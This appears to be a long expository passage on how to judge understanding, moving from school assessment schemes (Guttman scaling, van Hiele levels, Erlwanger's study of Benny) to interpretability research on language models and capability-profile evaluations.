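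With five levels, there are 32 possible patterns of passes and failures, and only six of them are in order: no passes, Level 1 only, Levels 1 and 2, and so on. Real answers rarely obey this perfectly, so Guttman counted how many responses one would have to change to put every pattern in order. Here are four learners, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, starting from Level 1:

| Learner | Pattern | Nearest pattern in order | Departures |
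|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 11111 | 11111 | 0 |
| Bob | 11100 | 11100 | 0 |
| Cem | 11010 | 11000 or 11110 | 1 |
| Dee | 10111 | 11111 | 1 |

Guttman's measure, called reproducibility, is the share of responses that are in order:

reproducibility = 1 − departures / responses = 1 − 2/20 = 0.90

Researchers conventionally accept a scale if its reproducibility is 0.90 or above, so these four learners' results just meet the threshold. That threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because learners who tossed a coin for each of the five levels would average about 0.78. The result also depends on how researchers count departures from the scale. Some compare each learner's pattern with the one predicted by the learner's total number of passes. Cem's three passes predict 11100, but his pattern differs from that in two places. Dee's pattern also differs in two places from the predicted 11110. This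 method gives four departures and a reproducibility of only 0.80.

Even a high figure describes the group, so it can hide a serious mistake about one person. Dee passes every level except Level 2. She is at Level 5 if her teacher chooses the closest pattern that fits the order of the levels, and at Level 1 if her teacher counts upwards until her first failure. Under Usiskin's rule she has no level. An evaluator who reported Level 5 would hide her failure at Level 2, which her teacher most needs to know about.

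### How well the order holds in people

The Ohio Department of Education's *van Hiele Model of Geometric Thinking* (2024) still states that a student has to progress through each of the van Hiele levels in order.

In an early test of this, Mayberry (1983) interviewed 19 trainee primary teachers in Georgia. She wrote questions at each level for seven concepts, including squares, circles and congruence, and had experts, including Pierre van Hiele, check them. Guttman's method supported the order of the levels within a concept. But the same trainee was often at different levels for different concepts, so a single level for geometry would have described many of them poorly. Her scoring was also fairly rough. Lawrie (1997) points out that she gave a yes-or-no answer the same weight as a complicated explanation, and that the mastery criterion varied between 50% and 100% depending on the concept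 and level.

Later studies mostly support the order of the first four levels. Gutiérrez and Jaime, in *Globality versus locality of the van Hiele levels of geometric reasoning*, tested trainee teachers on polygons, measurement and solids, and found a hierarchy in Levels 1 to 4 that didn't extend to Level 5. Chen, Senk and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Psychometric Properties and Level Classification of the van Hiele Geometry Test*, re-examined Usiskin's test with newer statistical methods. Their results also supported the hierarchy, though they suggested changing the mastery criteria.

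Gutiérrez, Jaime and Fortuny (1991), in *An Alternative Paradigm to Evaluate the Acquisition of the van Hiele Levels*, questioned whether a learner has to be at a single level. Earlier researchers had described students who mixed two levels as "in transition". Gutiérrez and colleagues thought the transition could take months or even years, and that a student's use of each level was worth measuring separately.

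They asked 50 people nine open-ended questions about solid shapes. Most of the participants were trainee teachers, and nine were eighth-grade pupils. They assigned each answer to a level of reasoning, then scored it from 0 to 100 by the standards of that level. A complete and correct answer got 100, while one that mixed two levels got 50 for the higher level. A wrong answer could still get 75 if the reasoning clearly belonged to the level. They then averaged over the questions to give each person a separate score for every level. In one of their worked examples, a student scored 100 for Level 1, 76 for Level 2, 37 for Level 3 and 5 for Level 4.

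The researchers gave more weight to reasoning than to the right conclusion. One question was whether a solid must have parallel opposite faces if it has a central point that bisects every segment drawn through it from surface to surface. One student said no, because a sphere has such a point and no parallel faces. Another said yes and gave a nearly complete proof. The researchers gave the first answer full marks at Level 3 and the second 80 at Level 4, though the two answers contradict each other.

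For 46 of the 50 people, the scores fell from each level to the next, as the hierarchy predicts. Part of this agreement comes from the scoring. Gutiérrez and colleagues assumed that an answer at one level showed complete mastery of any lower level the question could measure. They measured Levels 3 and 4 with the same four questions, so nobody could have scored higher at Level 4 than at Level 3. Levels 2 and 3 shared only one question, so exceptions were possible there, and all four people who broke the order had Level 2 scores that were too low to fit it. The researchers suggest that the cause might be the way these students had been taught, or a fault in the test or the scoring.

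Bloom's categories have done worse. The original taxonomy was meant to be cumulative, with each category requiring mastery of the simpler ones. If so, scores on neighbouring categories should correlate more strongly than scores on distant ones. In the simplest case, where knowledge affects application only through comprehension, the correlation between knowledge and application should be the product of their correlations with comprehension. If those are both 0.7, the correlation between knowledge and application should be 0.49.

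George Madaus and colleagues tested a model of this kind in 1973. They found a structure more like a Y than a single chain, with the simpler categories forming the stem and analysis and synthesis on separate branches. When they allowed for students' general ability, the links between the higher categories weakened, so a student who did well on two of them might just have been a strong student. Seddon reviewed the evidence in 1978 and concluded that nobody had shown whether the categories form a cumulative order. When Anderson and Krathwohl revised the taxonomy, they stopped requiring a strict cumulative order and let the categories overlap.

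### Benny's rules

A learner can also pass every level a school sets and still be badly wrong about the subject. In 1973 Stanley Erlwanger described a twelve-year-old American boy called Benny, whose school taught mathematics with booklets and tests that pupils worked through at their own pace. An aide marked the tests against a key, and a pupil who got about 80% could move on. Benny was making better progress than most, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils.

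Erlwanger asked Benny how he got his answers. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top number to the bottom one and put in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2. By the same method, 2/3 and 3/2 both came to 0.5, and this didn't bother him. When he added 0.3 and 0.4, he got 0.07. He explained that each number had one digit after the point, so the answer needed two.

That last rule is correct for multiplication, where 0.3 times 0.4 is 0.12. Suppose a test had eight decimal multiplications and two decimal additions. Benny could get all the multiplications right and both additions wrong, and would pass with exactly 80%. A mastery criterion is supposed to allow for careless slips, but someone who only adds up the marks can't tell two slips from two answers that are wrong for the same reason.

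Benny was often marked wrong for giving what he thought was the correct answer in another form, so he also came to believe that mathematics was a collection of rules somebody had made up and that his job was to find the answer on the key.

Erlwanger found all this out from Benny's outputs. Unlike the aide, he had the chance to ask how Benny had got an answer and then make up another question to see whether Benny would do the same thing. Benny was also willing to describe his rules, and his descriptions matched what he did.

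### What a levelled model needs

To infer anything from a level beyond the answers used to assign it, an evaluator has to assume that learners acquire the levels in order. In geometry, part of the order comes from the subject, since it is hard to prove something about parallelograms without knowing what they are. But part of it may come from school, where pupils name shapes for years before anyone asks them for a proof. The van Hieles' view that progress depends on teaching makes this more likely. An order that comes from the curriculum may not hold for a language model, which is trained on the whole subject in a different order.

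The evaluator also has to assume that the learner's rules are stable. Benny's mostly were, which is why Erlwanger could predict his answers. But Kurt VanLehn, who studied mistakes in subtraction, found that pupils sometimes switched from one faulty rule to another between tests, or even during a test. An assigned level may therefore soon be wrong, even if the pupil hasn't learnt or forgotten anything.

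Finally, the test writers have to know about the kinds of errors the learner makes. Many children always take the smaller digit from the larger, so they work out 42 − 17 as 35. A teacher who knows this includes a problem that needs borrowing, which a pupil with that rule gets wrong. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton catalogued dozens of such faulty rules in the 1970s, and a test writer can use the catalogue to choose problems on which different rules give different answers. If a pupil's rule is not in the catalogue, the test will reveal it only by luck.

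## The view that one has to look inside the system

Researchers can at least try to find a faulty rule by looking inside an AI system, whereas a teacher who can't guess a pupil's faulty rule can't read it off the pupil's brain. A language model's weights are numbers stored in a file. Its activations, the intermediate results it computes between taking in text and producing a token, are also numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use these numbers to work out how a model gets its answers.

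Block's table and the adding system that loses long carries both give good answers by the wrong procedure. On a model-based account, the faulty adder and a sound one differ in understanding even while their answers agree. Looking inside is also useful in practice, because someone who could read the faulty carrying rule in the system's workings would know which sums it might get wrong without first having to come across an error.

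Two systems with different procedures will usually disagree on some question, so people who rely on outputs can reply that a better test would find the difference. But some systems with different procedures give the same answer to every question.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small neural networks that give practically the same output for every possible input. Each network takes in the position of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces a whole picture. Both networks draw the same skull. Since the picture contains everything that either network can output, no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

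The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the program produced the next generation by altering the networks that generated them. The site set no target. The researchers started the second network with random weights and trained it with the standard method, which makes small corrections to the weights until the output matches a target, in this case the skull.

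Kumar and colleagues then made an image of what each neuron computes. The bred network treats the face as symmetrical from an early stage, and different neurons deal with the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network builds the skull out of a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the symmetry appears only in the final output. The researchers also varied the weights one at a time. One weight in the bred network changed how far the mouth was open, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight just distorted the picture. (They chose examples that showed each network at its best, and published the full set.)

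They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles the two sides of the face separately, although one piece of information would do for both. It is entangled because changing one part of the picture also changes others. They hypothesise that standard training tends to produce such representations, possibly in large language models too.

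Kumar and colleagues argue that the internal difference matters even when the picture is right, because it affects what a network can do next, such as draw a different face or learn from a new example. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes more generally how two representations can match in everything one observes and still respond differently to interventions. An account that defines understanding by abilities can allow for this by counting the ability to learn. An evaluator could train both networks to draw a winking skull and compare how quickly they learn. So the skulls are a problem for the view that a system's present answers are enough to judge its understanding, but not for every ability-based account.

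The evidence about language models is thin. GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time, which suggests that it had separate procedures for stationery and animals. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether GPT-4 has one procedure for adding things up or a larger number of separate ones. They also infer the models' internal structure from outputs, which their own experiment shows to be risky.

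They suspect that the order of learning is part of the cause. On Picbreeder, the skull's ancestors became symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull, and the later pictures inherited that symmetry. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may learn some makeshift arithmetic that it uses only for calculus. If so, a correct calculus answer would be weaker evidence that a model understands arithmetic than that a pupil does, because the pupil had to learn arithmetic first.

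### Finding a board inside a model

The skull networks are small enough to inspect neuron by neuron. In a language model, one neuron usually helps represent many unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across neurons instead. The activations at one stage of the computation form a long list of numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Many researchers assume that a model represents a feature of its input, such as furriness, as a direction in this space. A text about a kitten would then put the point further along the "furry" direction than a text about a frog.

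The best-known search for such directions used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". They didn't tell it the rules or that there was a board. It learned to produce legal moves reliably, even in games that began with an opening move the researchers had kept out of its training. Such games make up a quarter of all possible games.

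The model might have been keeping track of the board, or it might have picked up habits from the lists of moves. To find out whether the board was there, the researchers used a technique called probing:

1. Run the model on many games and record its activations after each move.
2. Label each recording with the true state of one square (empty, black or white).
3. Train a second, much simpler program, the probe, to predict the label from the activations alone.
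4. Test the probe on games it has not seen. If it does well, the activations contain information about that square.

The simplest kind of probe is linear. To detect a single feature, it computes

w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe has learnt, and b is a constant. The probe reports that the feature is present if the result is positive. In geometrical terms, w is the direction that stands for the feature.

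Linear probes did badly on Othello-GPT. Li's team got the error rate down to 1.7% with a more complicated probe, but a complicated probe might compute some of the board state itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by changing the labels. The model predicts both players' moves in turn, so they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With those labels, linear probes classified the squares almost perfectly.

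An accurate probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Researchers check this with a causal intervention:

1. Choose a position in which changing one disc would change which moves are legal.
2. Partway through the model's computation, alter its activations so that they represent the changed disc.
3. Let the model finish, and see whether its moves are legal on the real board or on the altered one.

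Both teams did this, and the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. The list of moves it had read hadn't changed, so it must have been relying on its representation of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) examined the question again in several other language models.

### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings like these to say what an evaluator should look for inside a model. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected and distinguish three tiers according to what the model connects.

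| Tier | What the model connects | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature that responds to all of them, responds most strongly to that thing alone, and affects the output |
| State-of-the-world | Things and the facts about them | Learnt links between features, or a representation that keeps up with changes |
| Principled | Many separate facts, through one rule | A circuit, meaning a group of components that together carry out a general procedure |

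Their main example of the conceptual tier is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in different languages, to indirect descriptions of it and to images of it. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge, so it wasn't simply a feature for bridges or landmarks. When researchers held its activation at ten times the normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

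Othello-GPT's board is an example of the second tier. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the third with a small network that Nanda and others trained to add on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 makes 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, few enough to memorise. At first the network memorised the sums in its training set and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other sums jumped to nearly 100%.

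The researchers examined the weights and found that the network had come to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here k is the number of times that the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The right answer always scores 1, the maximum. But if k is 1, an answer that is one too high scores 0.998, almost as high. If k is 50, that answer scores −0.94, but an answer that is nine too high scores 0.99. The network solves this by combining five circles with different values of k, since only the right answer scores well on all of them.

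A test on new sums would have revealed the rise in accuracy, though not the method behind it. The researchers also switched off parts of the network at different points in its training and found that the circle method was in place before accuracy on new sums peaked, which happened only as the memorised answers faded. In the meantime, an evaluator who looked only at outputs would have underrated the network. Someone with a model-based account can say that it already understood clock addition but something else was getting in the way. On an ability-based account, it didn't yet understand, because it couldn't reliably do the sums.

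These tiers are a little like the levels that teachers use, since SOLO also gives credit for connecting facts rather than listing them. But a teacher assigns a SOLO level to an answer and a van Hiele level to a learner, whereas a tier describes the mechanism that produced the answer. The answer 13 looks the same whether the model recalls it from memory or computes it using the circles. The tiers also don't rank a whole system, because a model may handle one topic with a general procedure and another by rote.

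A model may even use crude and better methods at once. Training need not remove a crude method when the model acquires a better one, so several can contribute to the same answer. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms. When Claude 3.5 completes a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the words "plays" and "sport" favour sports in general, while the name favours basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Claude also does addition by combining several partial methods. Even Othello-GPT uses many narrow rules, for example one that updates three particular squares if someone has just played A4 and two of its neighbours are occupied.

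Finding a good mechanism inside a model doesn't show that it determines the model's answer. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it, so the model is less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as that all vegetations are institutions. People also rely on shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think we are better at overriding them and looking for a few principles that explain a lot. They conclude that a model can have some understanding of a subject and still not deserve the trust we would give a person with the same understanding.

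### A city with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "north-east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers slightly altered the street lengths, and a third from random routes. All three did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time.

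The researchers use a simple game to show why predicting a legal move is easier than it sounds. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the discs, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore designed tests that used longer sequences of turns. In one, they took two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The same directions are possible after either route, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained on altered street lengths scored 0.05, and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50.

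They also tried to draw the city implied by the third model's directions, using 6,400 pairs of starting points and destinations. Their method kept to the real streets wherever the directions allowed, but the map still contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they instead used correct directions with random errors added at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to Manhattan.

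The flaw had practical consequences. When random detours replaced 1% of turns, the model trained on shortest routes went from producing valid routes 99% of the time to 69%. The model trained on random wandering still produced valid routes 74% of the time when detours replaced three quarters of its turns.

Vafa and colleagues discovered all this from the models' outputs. Probing the models' internals had revealed nothing wrong, and the problem showed up only when the researchers asked better questions. That counts in favour of the view that a bad test should be replaced with a better one.

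But the tests didn't show what the problem was. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found that the model trained on random wandering did contain an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. To check that the model used this information, they edited its activations to move the taxi to a different intersection, one turn from its destination. In 200 trials, the model chose the right turn for the new position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they inserted random intersections. They also found a kind of compass that represents the direction of the destination. When they fixed it to north or south, the taxi went that way.

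The model takes impossible turns because it confuses the taxi's intersection with another one. It represents thousands of intersections as directions in a few hundred dimensions, so the directions overlap, and noise from a wrong intersection can exceed a weak signal for the right one. This tends to happen late in a long ride when the taxi is still far from its destination, a situation that hardly ever occurred in training. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from the test in which two routes lead to the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations showed the right intersection at the end of both routes. When the researchers continually strengthened the signal for the taxi's true position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with the most disruptive detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%,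 so this confusion explains only some of those failures.

The 2024 tests correctly showed that the model was unreliable, but the conclusion that it lacked a proper map was wrong. A model that keeps losing track of its position may be as unreliable as one with a bad map, but the two problems need different fixes. The other two taxi models do have poor maps. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of their intersections met the 90% standard, even though nearly all their turns were legal and the earlier probe had read their positions correctly more than 90% of the time. The earlier figure is an average over positions and the newer one is a share of intersections, so they don't contradict each other, but they give very different impressions of the same models.

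### Orbits without gravity

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing what kept it in its orbit, which Isaac Newton later explained with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's laws. They trained a model on simulated planets until it could predict their paths accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't been trained on. Then they trained it on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. Scientists who know Newton's laws can infer a lot from a few observations, so a model that had learned those laws should have needed only a few examples.

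The model's force predictions were poor. When the researchers looked for a formula that would reproduce them, they found a law of gravity that made no sense and varied with the data they used. This too is a test of outputs, but it tests what a system readily learns as well as what it can already do. The test is demanding, because the original training required only positions, and a system can know a good deal about orbits without knowing about forces. Still, the result shows how accurate a system's predictions can be even when it has not learned the principle behind them.

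The same method suggested that Othello models tend to group boards by which moves are legal next, rather than by where the discs are. This kind of shortcut can exist alongside an accurate representation instead of replacing it. The taxi model also groups intersections that allow the same turns, and it has an accurate map as well. The grouping even helps the taxi model, because if it confuses two such intersections, its next turn will probably still be legal.

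### What researchers can read, and what they may miss

Othello-GPT and the taxi models are tiny compared with commercial systems. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Anthropic researchers have since traced the mechanisms behind particular answers from Claude 3.5 models, including how the models plan a poem, reach a medical diagnosis and refuse an unsafe request. Another group, led by Jack Merullo, removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived. So researchers can partly separate what a model has memorised from what it can work out.

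Reading individual concepts is harder. *Beyond Language* (2026) looked for a part of models' activity that represents a concept in the same way whatever format it comes in. When the researchers left half the concepts out of that search, probes were right about the omitted concepts 29 to 43% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This is clear evidence that something is shared across formats, but the probes are wrong too often to be relied on for reading a particular answer.

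Even with better tools, it is hard to cover all of a model's mechanisms. A trace explains one answer to one prompt, and in a model with many overlapping mechanisms, the next prompt may involve different ones. To list a model's features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. These items often match human concepts, but they can also split one feature into several or pick up statistical accidents, and researchers have obtained seemingly meaningful features even from models with random weights. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers some reassurance by proving that if models combine features in the simple way many researchers assume, there is only one correct way to break the activations down. But it also notes that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the assumption.

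Probes can also mislead by finding information that the system never uses. A scientist could find the jet stream in the numbers of a climate model that has no variable for it, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and colleagues found that they could read an intersection's latitude almost perfectly from the taxi model's activations, with a fit of 0.988 out of 1. But an untrained copy with random weights gave a fit of 0.534, so an evaluator needs this comparison to know how much of a probe's success comes from training.

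Interventions are the best answer to this, but they can also produce misleading results. Holding a feature at ten times its normal maximum puts a model in a state it would never reach by itself, and its behaviour there may not show how it normally works. Both methods also depend on a good guess about what to look for. Li's linear probes failed because they were trained to detect black and white discs instead of "mine" and "yours". Outsiders can't use either method on a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

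Even a perfect reading of a system's internals would leave open what counts as understanding. Beckmann and colleagues also trained a smaller taxi model on random wandering. By most of their measures its internal map was about as good as the larger model's, and by some it was slightly worse. But the smaller model drove better. It made no illegal turns on 96.7% of its rides, compared with 91.5% for the larger model, and it succeeded on 77.5% of rides with detours, compared with 63.1%. Someone who ranked the models by their maps alone might well choose the worse driver, yet it seems odd to say that a model understands Manhattan better, or even equally well, if it gets lost more often. A defender of the model-based view can sensibly reply that understanding a city includes being able to find one's place on the map, but one still has to watch a model drive to judge whether it does this well enough.

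## The view that a profile should replace a single level

People who favour profiles think that outputs reveal a good deal about what a system understands, but that a single level is a poor way to report it. They would instead report a capability profile, with a separate ability estimate for each kind of demand. A single grade for driving around Manhattan, for example, would hide the difference between a model that doesn't know the streets and one that knows them but loses its place after a detour. An early argument for profiles comes from Mayberry's study of trainee teachers, whom a single van Hiele level described badly.

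### Two systems with the same average

Suppose an evaluator measures two systems on two scales, knowledge and reasoning, where a higher number means the system can handle harder tasks. System A gets 4 for knowledge and 2 for reasoning. System B gets 2 for knowledge and 4 for reasoning. Both average 3, so an evaluator who reports one level will give them the same rating.

Now give both systems a logic puzzle about everyday objects, which demands 2 in knowledge and 4 in reasoning. System A knows more than enough about the objects but falls two levels short in reasoning, while System B just meets both demands. A simple way to turn these gaps into probabilities is

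chance of meeting a demand = 1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability))

which gives 50% when the ability equals the demand. System A has an 88% chance of meeting the knowledge demand and a 12% chance of meeting the reasoning demand. System B has a 50% chance of meeting each. If the puzzle requires both, and we treat them as independent hurdles, System A solves about 10% of such puzzles and System B solves 25%. On a question about a rare disease that demands 4 in knowledge and 2 in reasoning, the figures are the other way round.

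The calculation assumes that extra knowledge can't make up for weak reasoning. With some other pairs of abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. For example, a person with poor eyesight can recognise a friend by voice.

### From answers to a profile

The most developed method for measuring profiles comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Nature* under the same title. They tested 15 language models on 16,108 questions, which they took from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. The method has five steps:

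1. Write a scale for each kind of demand. There are 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for areas of knowledge, and the other two record how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a description and three sample questions for every level.
2. Rate every question on every scale. GPT-4o did this, which produced 289,944 ratings. The researchers also record how hard it is to guess the answer.
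3. Give the questions to a model and plot its success rate against the level of demand, one scale at a time.
4. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to each plot, and read off the demand at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the model's ability on that scale, and the 18 abilities make up its profile.
5. Train a small program to predict, from the ratings of a new question, whether the model will answer it correctly.

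To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions on each scale, with three people rating each question, and discussed their larger disagreements. The average agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the resulting human ratings was 0.86, on an index where researchers usually count 0.7 as good. Agreement among the human raters had been slightly lower, at 0.83.

The third step is hard because most questions require several abilities at once. A model may get a chemistry question wrong because of the arithmetic. So for each level of a scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions whose demands on all other scales are no higher than that level. For knowledge of natural science, that left 3,785 questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 on this scale, which means it should get about half of the questions right at that level of demand, more at Level 3 and fewer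 at Level 5.

Llama answered 62% of those 3,785 questions correctly. If someone added 500 copies of each Level 5 question, Llama's score would drop below 40%. Its estimated ability would stay at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same. Performance depends on which questions the examiner chose, and the ability estimate should depend on them much less.

The profiles showed patterns that a total score would hide. Larger models had more knowledge. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds (though only about 300 questions tested this last ability). The ratings also show what a benchmark measures. One set of civil service exam questions, presented as a test of logical reasoning, also depends considerably on several other abilities, so a low score wouldn't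 show that a model reasons badly.

### How well the scales predict

If the scales capture what makes questions hard for a model, an evaluator should be able to predict which new questions it will get wrong. Zhou and colleagues used a standard statistic to measure how well the program did this. Given two randomly chosen questions, one that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong, the statistic is the chance that the program rated the model as more likely to succeed on the first. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does using the model's average score as the prediction for every question, because then every question gets the same rating.

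They compared their program with two others that worked from the text of the questions. The averages in the table give more weight to stronger models.

| What the program learns from | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the scales | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Full text, read by a language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Average of numerical codes for the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

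The scales have no advantage on familiar tasks, but they do have one when the whole benchmark is new. Even there, a score of 0.747 means the program puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. That accuracy would help someone decide which answers to check first, but it isn't high enough to justify relying on a particular medical answer.

The predictions got much worse for reasoning models. The figure fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of hard questions, which is plausible because o1 got 84% of the whole set right. All 15 models are now old, so the scales would need harder levels to be very useful for assessing current ones. The researchers propose adding a second scale from 5 to 10 for the questions at the top of the present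 one.

These figures don't directly test the profile, because the program learns from the ratings and never sees the 18 abilities. Zhou and colleagues tested the profile itself with a formula. It compares each ability with the matching demand, as in the example of Systems A and B, and combines the results:

S = [(x₁^r + x₂^r + … + x₁₉^r) / 19]^(1/r)

Here x₁ to x₁₈ are the chances of meeting the 18 demands, x₁₉ is the chance of guessing the answer, and S is the predicted success. If r is 1, S is their ordinary average. For the logic puzzle, with two demands and no guessing, that average is 0.5 for both System A and System B. A smaller r gives more weight to the worst shortfall. With r at 0.25, System A gets 0.37 and System B still gets 0.5.

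The formula scored 0.757 with r at 0.25 and 0.741 with an ordinary average, so the extra weight on shortfalls helped only a little. With Bloom's categories in place of the scales, it scored 0.70. But a trained program given only ratings of how unusual, how long and how guessable each question was scored 0.742 on familiar tasks, and none of those three things is a kind of understanding. The comparison is slightly unfair to the profile, since nobody trained the formula, but it suggests that much of a model's success on familiar benchmarks depends on how the questions are set. On new benchmarks the same three ratings scored only 0.644, and there the other scales clearly add something.

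Prediction may also not require all eighteen scales. A program using six of the ratings scored 0.742 on new benchmarks, almost as well as one using all of them. However, the most useful ratings varied between model families, so an evaluator who kept only those six might have the wrong ones for the next model.

Models' estimates of their own performance show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate each of their answers on seven scales, including confidence, effort and ability. Effort ratings best predicted failure on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence ratings were the best predictors on recall tasks. Simply averaging the ratings gave worse predictions than using confidence alone, but programs that learned how to weight the ratings gave better ones.

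### The cost of detail

A profile needs many more questions than a single score. If a model gets 80% right on a test of 400 questions, the standard error is 2 percentage points. If the evaluator splits the test into 20 topics with 20 questions each, the standard error is 9 points for a topic and nearly 13 for the difference between two models on that topic. Across 20 topics, some large apparent strengths and weaknesses will turn up by chance.

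Zhou and colleagues can use 18 scales because a model, unlike a pupil, will answer 16,000 questions. Even so, they had few very hard questions. Other researchers have used the scales to ask fewer questions. *Scales++* (2025) describes how to use 16 of the scales to choose a small part of a benchmark to stand in for the rest.

Another approach is to write the questions with a profile in mind. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had language models write questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance, and labelled each question with the chapter it tests. They tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and report differences between models that existing benchmarks miss. A profile by chapter is easier for a buyer to use than a scale of logical reasoning, since a bank may want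 to know how well a model understands bond pricing. It also predicts less, because the bank can infer little about other subjects from a score for bond pricing.

### Ten domains of human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It breaks this standard into a profile of ten domains, each worth up to 10 points out of a total of 100. The profile is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from test results.

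| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

An evaluator learns more from the scores for each ability than from the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, but no one could infer either result from its total of 57%.

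*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an ordinary average, so strength in one domain can offset total failure in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories. Its speed still adds 9 points out of 100 to its total, although it can't retain anything new from one session to the next. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scores zero for storing memories. Neither total suits every user, since that zero matters to a company that wants an assistant to remember its clients but not to a lawyer who wants a contract summarised.

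The zero for memory also depends on what counts as the system. Reynolds notes that current models compensate by taking in very long texts or looking things up in an external store. A model with a program that saves its notes is a different system from the model alone, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, and may deserve a different memory score.

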